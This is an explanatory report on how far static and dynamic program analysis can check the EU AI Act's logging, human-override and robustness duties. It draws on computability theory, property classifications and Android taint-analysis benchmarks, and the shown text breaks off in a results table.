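# What program analysis can verify about AI logging, human override and robustness duties

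## The legal duties and the two ways of examining a program

Program analysis means examining a computer program to find out what it does or could do. Engineers use it mainly to find bugs and security holes, and for about a decade researchers have also used it to check whether phone apps handle personal data as their makers promise in writing. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, creates another possible use. It requires AI systems in sensitive fields to record what they do, to let people overrule or stop them, and to cope with errors and attacks. These duties all concern, at least in part, how software behaves, so an inspector could try to check them by reading the software or by running it. The practical question is which duties such a check can cover and how often it would be wrong.

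### The duties in the AI Act

The Act's heaviest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, and a system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. Annex III lists high-risk uses. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives examples that include software that sorts job applications, scores exams, rates borrowers or identifies people remotely from biometric data. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as the one on medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under that annex if it is a safety component of a product covered by one of those laws and the product has to pass an outside assessment.

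Most of the duties fall on the provider, who develops an AI system (or has someone else develop it) and puts it on the market. The deployer, who uses the system professionally, has fewer duties. If a bank buys credit-scoring software, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

Article 12 deals with logs. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over its lifetime. The events have to be relevant to spotting risks and substantial changes, to the provider's monitoring after sale, or to the deployer's monitoring during use. For most systems that is all Article 12 contains. It has a definite list only for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Logs of those systems must show at least:

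- the start and end date and time of each use;
- the reference database against which the system checked the input;
- the input data that led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

The verifiers' names matter because Article 14(5) bars a deployer from acting on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

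Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers have this duty only for logs "under their control", so a deployer may have nothing to keep if the logs are on the provider's servers.

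Article 14(4) requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists as points (a) to (e). Points (d) and (e) concern control. Under point (d), overseers can decide not to use the system, or can "disregard, override or reverse" its output. Under point (e), they can intervene or use a "stop" button or similar procedure to bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". The provider may build such measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both, so the lack of a stop function in the provider's code doesn't prove a breach by itself. Article 26(2) also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it.

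Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, is the least specific of these texts. High-risk systems must reach an "appropriate level" of all three, perform consistently, and be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults inside the system or around it. Providers may use backup or fail-safe plans to achieve this. The European Commission's *Article 15* page also covers attackers who poison training data or craft inputs to make a model err, and systems that keep learning from their own biased output. Providers must declare accuracy figures in the instructions for use, but the article sets no threshold for them.

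### When the duties start, and what is still missing

None of these duties is binding yet. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force six days earlier and postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service last updated on 21 October 2026, gives the same dates. Legislators attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. They did not change the wording of Articles 12, 14, 15, 19 and 26.

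They did change who has to comply. A system put on the market before the duties start to apply to it has to meet them only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An inspector in 2028 will therefore have to find out when the first unit of a system went on sale, and whether anyone has redesigned it since, before checking its logs. Machinery now falls under its own law instead, and the Commission must add matching requirements to that law by August 2028. A system that meets the cybersecurity requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on digital products, will count as meeting those of Article 15.

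For program analysis, the missing standards are a bigger problem than the dates. An analyst needs a specification, a precise statement of what a program must or must not do. "Keep the logs for six months" and the biometric list in Article 12(3) come close to being specifications, but "an appropriate level of robustness" does not. Harmonised standards are supposed to fill the gap, since the law presumes that a system conforming to them complies with the Act. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

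Standards for logging are further along than those for most topics. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), whose first part covers logging, went out to the member bodies for comment in May 2026, and an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, noted in June that neither was finished. *EU AI Act* (2025), an earlier summary of the drafts by the German electrical engineering association VDE, gives an idea of their content. Routine operation, automated checks and human interventions should all trigger a log entry. Entries should hold time stamps, component identifiers, error codes and the system's response to an error (retries, fallbacks, escalation to a person).

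The drafts' logging requirements are much easier to check than Article 12's. But the drafts set no format for the entries, and a provider may implement logging in software, hardware or both. A tool that searches source code for logging commands would wrongly flag a system that logs in hardware as non-compliant.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, puts duties on businesses that offer "high-impact" AI. In *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*, the lawyer 이 (2026) lists traceable grounds for decisions and proper human supervision among the practical issues. In November, 김 (2026) reported in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* that critics in South Korea complain it is unclear who owes which duty.

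### What an AI system consists of

The duties apply to an AI system, which includes more than its source code. A bank's system for screening loan applications is one example.

| Part | In the loan system | How much of it the source code contains |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Instructions that fetch an application, obtain a score from a model and compare it with a cutoff | All of it, except libraries that other people wrote |
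| Model weights | The numbers that training produced and that turn an application into a score | Usually just a file name, or the address of another company's model |
| Prompts and settings | Written instructions to a language model, the cutoff, the level of detail in the logs | Sometimes all; often these sit in separate files that staff can edit |
| Infrastructure | Servers, databases, the place where logs end up, the schedule that deletes them | Only what the team has written down as configuration files |
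| People | The clerk who reviews a refusal, the manager who can switch the system off | The screens and buttons they use |

The legal duties depend only partly on code. Code usually writes the log entries, but keeping them for six months depends on infrastructure, and a thirty-day deletion schedule would breach Article 26(6) however good the code is. A stop button is code, but whether anyone on the night shift has the authority to press it depends on the bank. Robustness depends heavily on the weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody can read the way a programmer reads instructions.

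The provider may not have all the parts of its system, because many companies build on a model that another company runs. Under Article 25(4), as the 2026 European Union regulation rewrote it, a supplier of models, tools, services or components for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the provider on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose AI models are not. An inspector examining the model may therefore depend on a contract between two other parties.

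### One program, examined two ways

Static analysis examines a program's code without running it. Dynamic analysis runs the program and records what it does. The ten lines of Python code below, which could be part of the loan system, show the difference. The program takes a score that a model elsewhere has already produced, turns it into an answer, and writes the answer to an audit log, a stored record of the system's actions that someone can check later.

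```
 1  import json, logging, sys
 2  settings = json.load(open("settings.json"))
 3  logging.basicConfig(filename="audit.log", level=settings["log_level"])
 4  def decide(applicant, score):
 5      if applicant["amount"] > 50000:
 6          return "refer to a person"
 7      answer = "accept" if score >= settings["cutoff"] else "reject"
 8      logging.info("%s %s %s", applicant["id"], score, answer)
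 9      return answer
10  print(decide(json.loads(sys.argv[1]), float(sys.argv[2])))
```

Line 2 reads a settings file. Line 3 opens the audit log and sets how important a message must be for the program to record it. Lines 4 to 9 make the decision, and line 10 starts the process with the applicant's details and score.

A static tool would trace every route from line 4 to an answer. The route for anyone who asks for more than 50,000 leaves at line 6, before the logging at line 8, so the program can give an answer without recording it. The tool can find this without running the program, even if nobody has yet asked for so large a loan.

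The tool has no access to the settings file. Line 8 writes a message at the "info" level, which goes into the log if the file sets the logging level to "info". If an administrator has set it to "warning", Python silently drops the message and the log stays empty. The tool's designers must either assume that line 8 works, and miss the fault at banks with the wrong setting, or have the tool raise an alarm at every bank, including those with the right one.

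A tester who runs the program doesn't have this difficulty, because she can look in the audit log. She enters a loan of 20,000 and a score of 0.8, with the cutoff at 0.6, gets "accept", and checks the log for an entry. She then tries a score of 0.3, gets "reject", and checks again. If both entries are there, she may well conclude that the logging is sound, but she would be wrong, because neither run went through line 6.

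The program has three possible paths (refer, accept, reject), and she has tested two of them, a path coverage of two thirds. She could easily have tested the third, but real software often has too many paths to test them all. Thirty independent yes-or-no decisions in a row make more than a billion paths. Her result also holds only for the settings file on her test machine, and the bank's may differ.

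Using both methods works well here, with the static tool flagging suspicious routes and a test run confirming them. An entry in this log would read "INFO:root:4711 0.8 accept", because Python's default format includes no time. Both methods would reveal the missing time, but neither can determine whether it breaches the law. For face recognition it clearly would, since Article 12(3) requires start and end times. For lending, Article 12 requires logging only of events relevant to the article's purposes, and until the standards are final somebody has to decide whether an undated entry is enough.

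### Counting the errors

A checking tool can report a problem that does not exist, which is a false positive, or miss a real problem, which is a false negative.

Suppose an inspector runs a tool over 200 loan programs to find those that can give an answer without logging it, and that 40 of the programs really have this fault. The tool reports 50 programs. Close reading by experts then gives these counts:

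| | Fault present | No fault |
|---|---|---|
| Tool reports a fault | 30 | 20 |
| Tool reports nothing | 10 | 140 |

Precision is the share of reported problems that are real, here 30 of 50, or 60%. Recall is the share of real problems that the tool reports, here 30 of 40, or 75%. The 20 false positives lower precision, and the 10 false negatives lower recall. A tool can easily do well on one measure alone. A tool that reports all 200 programs has perfect recall but a precision of 20%, and a tool that reports only the most blatant case probably has perfect precision but a recall of 2.5%.

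Precision also depends on how common the fault is. If the same tool scans 2,000 programs, of which 40 again have the fault, it still finds 30 of them. But it wrongly reported 20 of the 160 faultless programs before, or one in eight, and at that rate it will now wrongly report 245 of the 1,960 faultless ones. Precision drops from 60% to about 11%, although the tool hasn't changed. Precision measured on a test set full of faults is therefore a poor guide to precision in a scan of a whole market, where most programs may not have the fault.

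Recall is harder to measure than precision. Experts can measure precision by checking the tool's reports by hand, but to measure recall they must know about every fault, including those the tool missed. In practice, this means reading all the code or planting the faults themselves. Studies of real software therefore tend to report precision but not recall. Without recall figures, a short list of findings could mean that the software has few faults or that the tool missed many.

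### Why the evidence comes from phone apps

Nobody has a long record of such figures for the AI Act's duties, which don't yet apply, and researchers have only begun to study the code of AI agents (programs in which a model chooses and carries out actions). The longest record of checking software against written commitments comes from apps for Android, Google's phone operating system.

App makers publish their commitments in privacy policies, and some of these commitments are fairly concrete. If a policy says "We do not share your location", a researcher can check whether location data travel from the phone to another company's server. The programs are public too. Google's Play store alone has offered well over a million apps at a time for most of the past decade. The package that a phone downloads contains the app's compiled code, which tools can turn back into something readable, and anyone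 can install the app on a test phone and watch its traffic. Researchers can therefore do both static and dynamic analysis without the maker's permission, and they have been building tools for them since about 2010, often testing one another's.

High-risk AI systems are mostly less accessible than Android apps. Many run on the provider's own servers, where an outsider sees only the system's answers. The 2026 European Union regulation lets the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for certain systems built on general-purpose models, order operators to give it access to their systems and explain them, but gives outside researchers no such power. Results from Android therefore probably overstate what an outsider could find out about an AI system. An inspector with full access to code, settings and servers would start from a better position than the app researchers did.

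Even with apps, a mismatch between code and policy does not prove a breach of law. The user may have consented on a screen that the tool never opened, or the policy may allow the transfer in a paragraph that the tool misread. Such a finding is a potential inconsistency. Whether it counts as "real" in a precision figure depends on whether the researchers checked only that the data left the phone or also read the policy as a lawyer would.

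## What theory says can be decided from a program

Better engineering can remove many of a checking tool's errors, but not all of them. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that, for almost any question about what programs do, no method gives the right answer for every program. Some writers on law and technology go further than the theorem and infer that regulators cannot verify software in general. For the AI Act's duties, stating exactly what to check is often the harder problem.

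### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can always finish and give the right answer to a non-trivial question about a program's behaviour, such as "can this program send an answer without logging it?" A question is non-trivial if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. According to the newsletter Computer Things, this rules out tools such as perfect bug finders and perfect checkers of whether a new version of a program still works like the old one.

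The short proof for the logging question relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no algorithm can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will finish or run forever. If such an algorithm existed, someone could write a program that reads another program's text, uses the algorithm to predict whether that program finishes when it reads its own text, and then does the opposite. When this new program reads its own text, the algorithm's prediction is wrong either way.

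Now suppose that a company sells a perfect logging checker. Take any program P and any input x, and write this:

```
def puzzle():
    run_silently(P, x)    # do whatever P does with x, discard its output
    send("reject")        # an answer with no log entry
```

The puzzle program sends an unlogged answer exactly when P finishes on x. A perfect logging checker would therefore reveal whether P finishes, but no algorithm can always determine that, so such a checker cannot exist. The same argument works if the puzzle program's last line instead makes an unapproved payment or sends a user's location to an advertiser.

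The legal scholar Deven Desai disputes the assumption, common among people who call for transparency, that a regulator with the source code can work out what the software will do. In the slides *Algorithms and the Law*, Desai points out that no tool can find every possible crash in every program, and infers that a general tool for outside inspectors may not be available. Desai and the computer scientist Joshua Kroll made the argument at length in *Trust But Verify* (2017).

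Rice's theorem implies only that every checker fails on some program. A simple tool can still completely analyse the ten-line loan program, which has three paths. The theorem also gives no error rate, so it would hold whether a tool was correct on 99% of the programs that banks use or on 9%. The puzzle program would be unusual in practice, although someone who wanted to hide an unlogged answer might have a reason to write it.

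### Four ways around the theorem

A tool can stay useful by accepting errors of one kind only. A sound analysis misses no violation of the kind it checks, at the price of false alarms. It works by considering more behaviour than the program really has. Take this fragment:

```
large = applicant["amount"] > 50000
if large:
    write_log(applicant)
check_address(applicant)
if large:
    refer(applicant)
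```

A person can see that every referral has a log entry, because the two conditions are the same. A tool that treats the conditions separately will consider four routes, one of which skips the log and then refers the applicant, so it will raise a false alarm. But if such a tool reports no violations, there are none. In 2003 the analyser Astrée showed that the flight-control software of the Airbus A340, 132,000 lines of code, was free of errors such as division by zero, without raising a false alarm. Its designers had tuned it to that family of programs, which avoid the features that are hardest to analyse.

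Another approach is to check something finite. Rice's theorem assumes unlimited memory, but a real computer has a limited number of states, so in principle a checker could go through them all. But one kilobyte of memory already has about 10^2466 possible states, so engineers describe the part that interests them as a much smaller model. An approval procedure might have six states (waiting, proposed, approved, refused, running, stopped), and a tool can search every route through them in well under a second. The result applies only to the model, so somebody still has to show that the code behaves like it. Engineers can also check the real code on a limited set of inputs, such as messages under a certain length.

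The theorem also doesn't rule out proving a fact about one particular program. Finding a proof may take years, but a small program can reliably check a finished one. A regulator could leave finding the proof to the provider and only run the proof checker.

The remaining option is to require code that is easy to check, and this is the remedy that Desai favours. A provider promises to build the software in a specific way, and the inspector verifies the promise. For the loan system the promise could be that every answer leaves through one function:

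```
def release(applicant, answer):
    write_log(applicant["id"], answer)   # halts the program if writing fails
    send(answer)
```

The inspector then needs to know whether "send" appears anywhere else. Rice's theorem doesn't cover this question, because it is about the program's text rather than its behaviour. She would also have to ban the tricks by which Python code can call a function without naming it. A program that logs correctly in five separate places would still fail the rule. No article of the AI Act obliges providers to write code this way, though a technical standard could recommend it.

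### Properties of one run and properties of many

How hard a requirement is to check also depends on its logical shape. One run of a program is a sequence of events, and a property is the set of runs that a requirement allows. In 1985 the computer scientists Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider set out precise definitions of two basic kinds:

- A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens. If a run violates it, some finite beginning of that run already does, and no continuation can repair the damage.
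- A liveness property is a requirement that something good eventually happens. Every finite beginning, however unpromising, has some continuation that satisfies it.

"Defining Liveness" (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) proves that every property combines a safety property, which says that something bad never happens, and a liveness property, which says that something good eventually happens. In the rule "Log every answer before sending it, and answer every applicant", the first half is a safety property and the second is a liveness property. A finite test run can show that a program violates a safety property, but no finite run can show that it violates a liveness property, because an applicant who has waited a year may still get an answer tomorrow.

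Some requirements, such as "similar inputs get similar outputs", are conditions on a program's whole set of runs. If a bank rejects an applicant who earns 30,000 a year, we can't judge that run against this requirement until we compare it with the run for an otherwise identical applicant who earns 30,001. Michael Clarkson and Schneider called such requirements hyperproperties in a 2008 paper. Requirements on averages are also hyperproperties, because an average is calculated over many runs.

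| Requirement | Kind | What refutes it | Can a monitor enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action without a prior log entry | Safety | One run, up to the unlogged action | Yes |
| No action without prior approval | Safety | One run, up to the unapproved action | Yes |
| Stop takes effect within k steps | Safety | One run, up to k steps after the stop command | Yes, if it can halt the program |
| Stop eventually takes effect | Liveness | No finite run | No |
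| Similar inputs get similar outputs | Hyperproperty | Two runs side by side | No |

The last column covers run-time monitors, programs that track another program's events and halt it just before one that would break a rule. Schneider proved in 2000 that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, because the decision to halt has to be based on the run so far. No partial run violates a liveness property, so there is never a reason to halt, and a hyperproperty depends on other runs as well. Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker showed in 2005 that monitors that can insert or hold back events can enforce somewhat more. Such a monitor could write the missing log entry itself instead of halting a loan decision.

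Rice's theorem doesn't apply to runtime monitors, because they check only the current run. A monitor must have access to the relevant events, and the program must not be able to bypass it. An inspector can't learn anything from a monitor about a program that hasn't run yet.

Of the two similar stop requirements in the table, only the one with a deadline is testable in the strict sense. Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act sets no deadline, so read literally, it would allow a stop button that takes a week to halt the system. A standard that fixed a value for k would turn the duty into a safety property, which a monitor could enforce by killing the program at step k. This would not settle whether the program had stopped "in a safe state", for example if it was killed halfway through a bank transfer.

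Article 14 is also hard to check because it requires that overseers be able to override the system. A year of runs without an override is consistent with a working override function or with none at all. The duty requires that from every point in a run, some continuation exists in which a person overrides the output. This is a condition on the set of possible runs, so it is a hyperproperty. A static tool can look for a path from each point to the override code, but a tester has to trigger the override.

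### The same logic with a different vocabulary

Researchers who compare Android apps with their privacy policies look for data that leave the phone without a matching disclosure. An inspector who checks an AI system's logs would look for actions without a matching log entry. The two rules have the same form:

- If the program sends data d to recipient r, then the policy discloses that r receives d.
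- If the program takes action a, then the program has already logged a.

Keeping sensitive data inside an app and logging every action taken on a model's output are both safety properties, so a single bad event violates either one. Static tools can search for violations of both in similar ways. For apps, the usual technique is taint analysis, which traces data from a sensitive source to a place where it leaves the program. To find unlogged actions, a tool can trace paths from the point where the model returns its output to the point where the program acts on it, and report any path that does not pass through a logging command.

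The tools need a list of the commands that count, and this is where Android apps differ from AI systems. To get the phone's location, an ordinary Android app has to use one of a small number of documented operating system commands, such as "getLastKnownLocation". Google defines these commands, and they are the same in every app, so a researcher can write the list once and use it on a million apps. The list will have gaps, but anyone can see what is on it.

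Nobody has defined a standard command for a "relevant event" or for "human approval". A Python program might log through the standard logging module, a plain file, a database or another company's monitoring service. Approval might be a typed "y", a click on a web page, a reply in a chat channel or a field that a supervisor changes in a spreadsheet. The action itself could be an e-mail, a payment or a changed record. Names don't settle the matter, as this function shows:

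```
def supervisor_approved(action):
    return True    # TODO: ask the supervisor
```

A tool that looks for approval steps (points in a program where a person must agree before it continues) by name would accept this one. A better tool would detect that the function always returns the same answer, but it would have more trouble detecting a web page that approves everything if nobody responds within thirty seconds. Someone has to list the commands that count for each system, and every mistake in that list leads to a false alarm or a missed fault, however good the analysis is.

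### Turning legal text into logic

A specification for a legal duty has to come from the law, and researchers have tried to translate laws directly into formal logic. In the most thorough early attempt, in 2010, Henry DeYoung and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University translated all the rules on disclosing personal information in HIPAA, the US law that covers medical records, and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which covers US financial institutions. They had to develop their own logic because the clauses depend on the purpose of a disclosure, on deadlines and on one another. The translation also exposed ambiguities in the legal text.

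HIPAA suits this treatment better than most laws do, because its typical clause specifies who may send what kind of record to whom and under which conditions. But some of these conditions can't be decided by any program. For example, a hospital may disclose a record if it believes "in good faith" that this is necessary to prevent a serious and imminent threat. A formula can contain a symbol for that belief, and a computer can reason correctly with the symbol, but a person has to supply its value. Later tools that checked logs against the HIPAA formulas therefore left such parts to people.

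Privacy policies are vaguer. *The Privacy Quagmire* (Zhao, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025) describes four obstacles to translating them. Terms such as "business operations" have no definition that a computer could use. Older lists of data categories don't include the new kinds of data that keep appearing. A tool that processes each sentence separately treats a general promise followed by an exception as a contradiction. And a phrase like "when required by law" depends on texts outside the policy.

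One approach uses a language model to split each policy statement into sender, receiver, the person concerned, type of data, action and condition. The system then turns these into logical formulas, keeping every undefined term as a named placeholder. A solver, a program that works out whether one formula follows from others, can then determine whether a given practice follows from the policy. If the answer depends on a placeholder, a person has to decide what the term means.

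Zhao and colleagues tried this on the policies of TikTok and Meta, extracting relations such as "user provides email". TikTok's policy (about 15,000 words) yielded 974 relations and Meta's (over 40,000 words) yielded 3,801. A solver could not handle all of these at once, so the system first picked out the relations relevant to each question, on average 6 for TikTok and 18 or 19 for Meta. It then answered 23 questions without running out of time, in under four seconds on average. Zhao and colleagues judged accuracy by reading examples, and one of their own examples seems to contain a mistake. Under TikTok's policy, TikTok accesses a user's phone contacts, but in the extracted relation the user does.

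The placeholder method would also work for the AI Act, whose terms "appropriate" and "relevant" are much like "legitimate purposes". A checker could report that a system logs every relevant event, provided that the relevant events are refusals, referrals and overrides. A lawyer can dispute that condition, whereas a bare "compliant" leaves her nothing specific to dispute. But few people have worked on translating legal duties into requirements a program can check. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis et al., 2026), a review of formal methods for fact-checking, sorted 121 works by what they formalised. At the level of regulatory obligations, it found almost only laws and background material, and hardly any methods. Fact-checking is a narrow field, but the gap probably extends beyond it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists the translation of governance goals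 into requirements as an unsolved problem.

Even with a perfect translation, a checker would lack some of the facts it needs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) sets out what an automatic inspector for AI laws would need to know, and much of it isn't in the code. A system's intended use determines which rules apply to it. The same ten lines of Python are high-risk if they screen loan applicants, but probably not if they sort entries for a poetry prize. Whether the system is open source can also matter.

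### Sorting the AI Act's clauses

The categories above can now be applied to the Act's own clauses.

| Clause | Kind of requirement | What a checker still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12(1), record relevant events | Safety | A list of relevant events |
| Article 12(3), four items for remote biometric identification | Safety | The names of the fields in the system's log |
| Articles 19 and 26(6), keep logs at least six months | Safety | Access to the settings that delete logs |
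| Article 14(4)(d), overseers can override | Hyperproperty | A definition of "override" for the system |
| Article 14(4)(e), stop in a safe state | Liveness, or safety with a deadline | The deadline, and a definition of "safe state" |
| Article 14(5), two people confirm a biometric match | Safety | Evidence that both are competent |
| Article 15, consistent and resilient performance | Hyperproperty | Thresholds |
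| Article 26(2), competent overseers with authority | Not a property of the program | Everything |

Article 12(1) requires that a system "technically allow" logging, so on a literal reading a system with its logging switched off would pass. The table assumes the stricter reading, under which the events must be logged. For Article 15, an inspector can at least test a system against the accuracy figures its provider has declared, much as researchers test an app against its privacy policy.

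Logging and approval are easier to verify than robustness because a checker can ignore the model. In the loan system, a tool can assume that the model's score might be any number and still establish that every answer passes through the log. This works as long as the model can act only through the code that the tool has examined. Robustness depends on what the model does with its inputs, so a checker has to analyze the model itself, and proofs about neural networks are a separate and harder field.

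*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account so far of what an official assessment of these clauses would look like in practice. It divides the Act's requirements into 11 areas and 48 smaller requirements, and attaches 66 verification methods to them. It labels each method as either a control, which examines safeguards, documents and organisation, or a test, which measures how the system behaves. It also labels each method by whether it examines the data, the model, the organisation's processes, the final product or several of these.

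| Area | Methods | Of which tests | Process, not product | Product, not process | Both | Data or model only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | 7 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Robustness | 7 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Record-keeping | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Other eight areas | 48 | 8 | 29 | 11 | 5 | 3 |
| All | 66 | 13 | 35 | 15 | 10 | 6 |

Of the 66 methods, 45 examine a process and 25 examine the finished product; 10 do both. Only 13 are tests, and none belongs to oversight or record-keeping, the two areas where the logical form of the duties is best suited to a program check.

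The labels are rough. Confirming that an operator can take control at any time is labelled a "control", though a tester could check it in a minute by trying. Checking the logs appears in three areas, twice labelled as process and once as product. Several of the robustness "tests" are questions about whether the provider has run a test, for instance by deliberately causing faults. The count therefore reflects how these researchers expect assessors to work more than what is technically possible.

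Buscemi and colleagues applied their scheme to software that the Swedish truck maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks inside vehicles. Their evidence for manual override is that engineers can overrule the software's decisions and relabel its data during development. This is useful, but Article 14 concerns oversight while the system is in use. An inspector who checked only that an override exists would miss the difference, and so would a tool that found an override function somewhere in the code.

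### What a proof costs

A proof is the strongest possible evidence that a program meets a clause with a clear specification, but until recently proofs took too much work for almost everyone. The standard example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls access to a computer's hardware). In 2009, its developers finished proving that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what their specification requires. The work took about 20 person-years, or around two lines of code per person per working day. About 11 of those person-years went into the proof itself, and the rest into methods and tools that later projects could reuse.

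Language models can now write machine-checkable proofs, so a proof like the one for the seL4 kernel would probably take less work today. The work also depends on how much the proof has to cover. The seL4 proof covers everything the kernel is supposed to do. Proving that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size is a much smaller job.

A proof that a program has no memory errors needs almost no specification work, because "no memory errors" means the same thing in every program. "No unlogged action" depends on the AI system, so somebody has to list the system's actions and logging commands before a person or a language model can start on a proof. If the list omits the e-mail function, the proof can be valid even though the system sends e-mails without logging them. A computer can check the steps of the proof, so an inspector's time is better spent checking the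 list.

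## Benchmark experiments with Android analysis tools

Researchers who check Android apps for leaks start from a list of Android's documented commands for reading private data and for sending data out. Their experiments therefore show what static analysis can do when most of the specification already exists. Nobody has yet written such a list for AI systems. The best tools find most of the leaks in small test programs but do much worse on real apps. In the most thorough re-test, the leading tool failed to finish analyzing 11 of 25 apps and missed more than three quarters of the known leaks.

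### How taint analysis follows data through an app

Taint analysis marks private data as tainted when a command, called a source, returns them. It reports a leak if the data reach a sink, a command that sends data out of the app, for example by text message or over the internet.

In 2014 Arzt, Rasthofer and colleagues, in *FlowDroid*, described a free tool of that name, which became the most widely used static analyser for Android apps. Their main example is an app that sends the user's password by text message. This is a shortened version:

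```
 1  class LoginScreen extends Activity {
 2      String name, pwd;
 3      void onRestart() {
 4          name = nameField.getText().toString();
 5          pwd = passwordField.getText().toString();
 6      }
 7      void sendMessage(View button) {
 8          String text = name + " " + pwd;
 9          sms.sendTextMessage("+44 ...", null, text, null, null);
10      }
11  }
```

FlowDroid analyses such an app in six steps:

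1. It unpacks the app into compiled code, a manifest (the file that declares the app's screens and background services) and layout files, which describe what is on each screen.
2. It looks for sources and sinks. The text-message command on line 9 is on its list of sinks. Line 5 is harder, because the same command reads password fields and harmless ones, so FlowDroid checks the layout file to see which kind of field this is.
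3. It works out where the program can start. An ordinary Java program begins with a method called "main", but an Android app has none. Android itself calls the app's methods as the user opens, leaves and returns to a screen, and this cycle is the app's lifecycle. FlowDroid generates an artificial main method that can call them in any order the lifecycle allows.
4. It adds the callbacks, which are methods that Android calls when something happens, such as the press of a button or a change of location. Nothing in the code above calls "sendMessage", because the layout file ties it to a button. A callback can set up further callbacks, so FlowDroid repeats the search until it finds no new ones.
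5. It draws up the call graph, a map of which method can call which.
6. It follows the tainted data along the call graph. The password taints "pwd" on line 5, then "text" on line 8, and reaches the sink on line 9. The variable "name" stays clean, because FlowDroid tracks each field of an object separately. When tainted data go into an object, it also searches backwards for other variables that refer to the same object.

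The lifecycle matters because this app leaks the password only if line 5 runs before line 9, which happens when the user leaves the app, comes back and then presses the button. A tool that ignored "onRestart" would miss the leak. FlowDroid doesn't work out whether an "if" condition can ever be true, so it follows some routes that no real run would take and tends to raise false alarms. It is still not a sound analysis, since Arzt and colleagues concede that it can miss leaks, for instance when Android has callbacks they didn't know about or when several threads run at once.

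### From test apps to real apps

To measure precision and recall, Arzt and colleagues wrote DroidBench, a set of 39 tiny apps with 28 known leaks. FlowDroid found 26 of the leaks and raised 4 false alarms, so its precision was 86% and its recall 93%. Of two commercial tools, IBM's AppScan Source found only 14 leaks and HP's Fortify only 17, largely because they handled lifecycles and callbacks badly.

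The same team wrote the tool and the test, so the 93% recall applies only to kinds of leak the team had thought of. The team also left out implicit flows, in which a program reveals a secret without copying it, for instance by sending "yes" if the user is in Paris and "no" otherwise.

In 2018 Lina Qiu, Yingying Wang and Julia Rubin compared FlowDroid with two other tools, Amandroid and DroidSafe, under settings as similar as they could make them. FlowDroid's F-measure was 85%, Amandroid's 68% and DroidSafe's 92%. F-measure is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which lies closer to the lower of the two. *Analyzing Android Taint Analysis Tools* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) repeated the study with a newer version of DroidBench that had 49 additional apps, and the scores fell to 79%, 61% and 88%. Without the changed test apps, FlowDroid and Amandroid scored almost the same as in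 2018, so the new test cases account for nearly all of the drop. FlowDroid's precision was as good as in 2014, but its recall had fallen to 72%.

In *Do Android Taint Analysis Tools Keep Their Promises?*, Pauck, Bodden and Wehrheim (2018) built a testing framework called ReproDroid and used 235 test apps to compare the published scores of six tools with their own measurements. On versions of DroidBench older than 3.0, FlowDroid's F-measure was 9% below the published one, and the other tools with published scores fell 19% to 25% short. DIALDroid, which is designed to track data passed between apps, scored 63% on a set where its developers had reported 91%. Bodden co-authored FlowDroid, whereas Zhang and colleagues had no part in developing any of the tools they tested.

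Nobody has a complete list of the leaks in real apps against which to measure recall. Pauck and colleagues paired every source with every sink in 30 real apps and got 841,514 possible leaks. The six tools together reported 1,007 of them. The researchers checked by hand only the 26 that at least two tools had reported, and confirmed 22. FlowDroid had found all 22, but its recall was not necessarily 100%, because a leak that every tool missed was never checked.

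Zhang and colleagues took a better approach by choosing apps whose leaks they could find without the tools. An app with its own login has to send the password to a server, and security companies had published what certain spyware apps steal. Two of the researchers traced the data by hand through 19 login apps and six spyware apps, all from Google Play. The team then ran FlowDroid on each app, allowing up to three days and 256 gigabytes of memory.

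FlowDroid finished analyzing 14 of the 25 apps and found leaks in two of them. It found 19 of the 82 leaks on the list, a recall of 23%. Even this is too high, since 14 of the 82 were listed only because FlowDroid had reported them and the researchers had agreed. Without those, it found 5 of 68, or about 7%. It detected the password transfer in only one of the 19 login apps.

| Test of FlowDroid | Programs | Precision | Recall |
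|---|---|---|---|
| Arzt and colleagues, 2014 | 39 hand-made apps | 86% | 93% |
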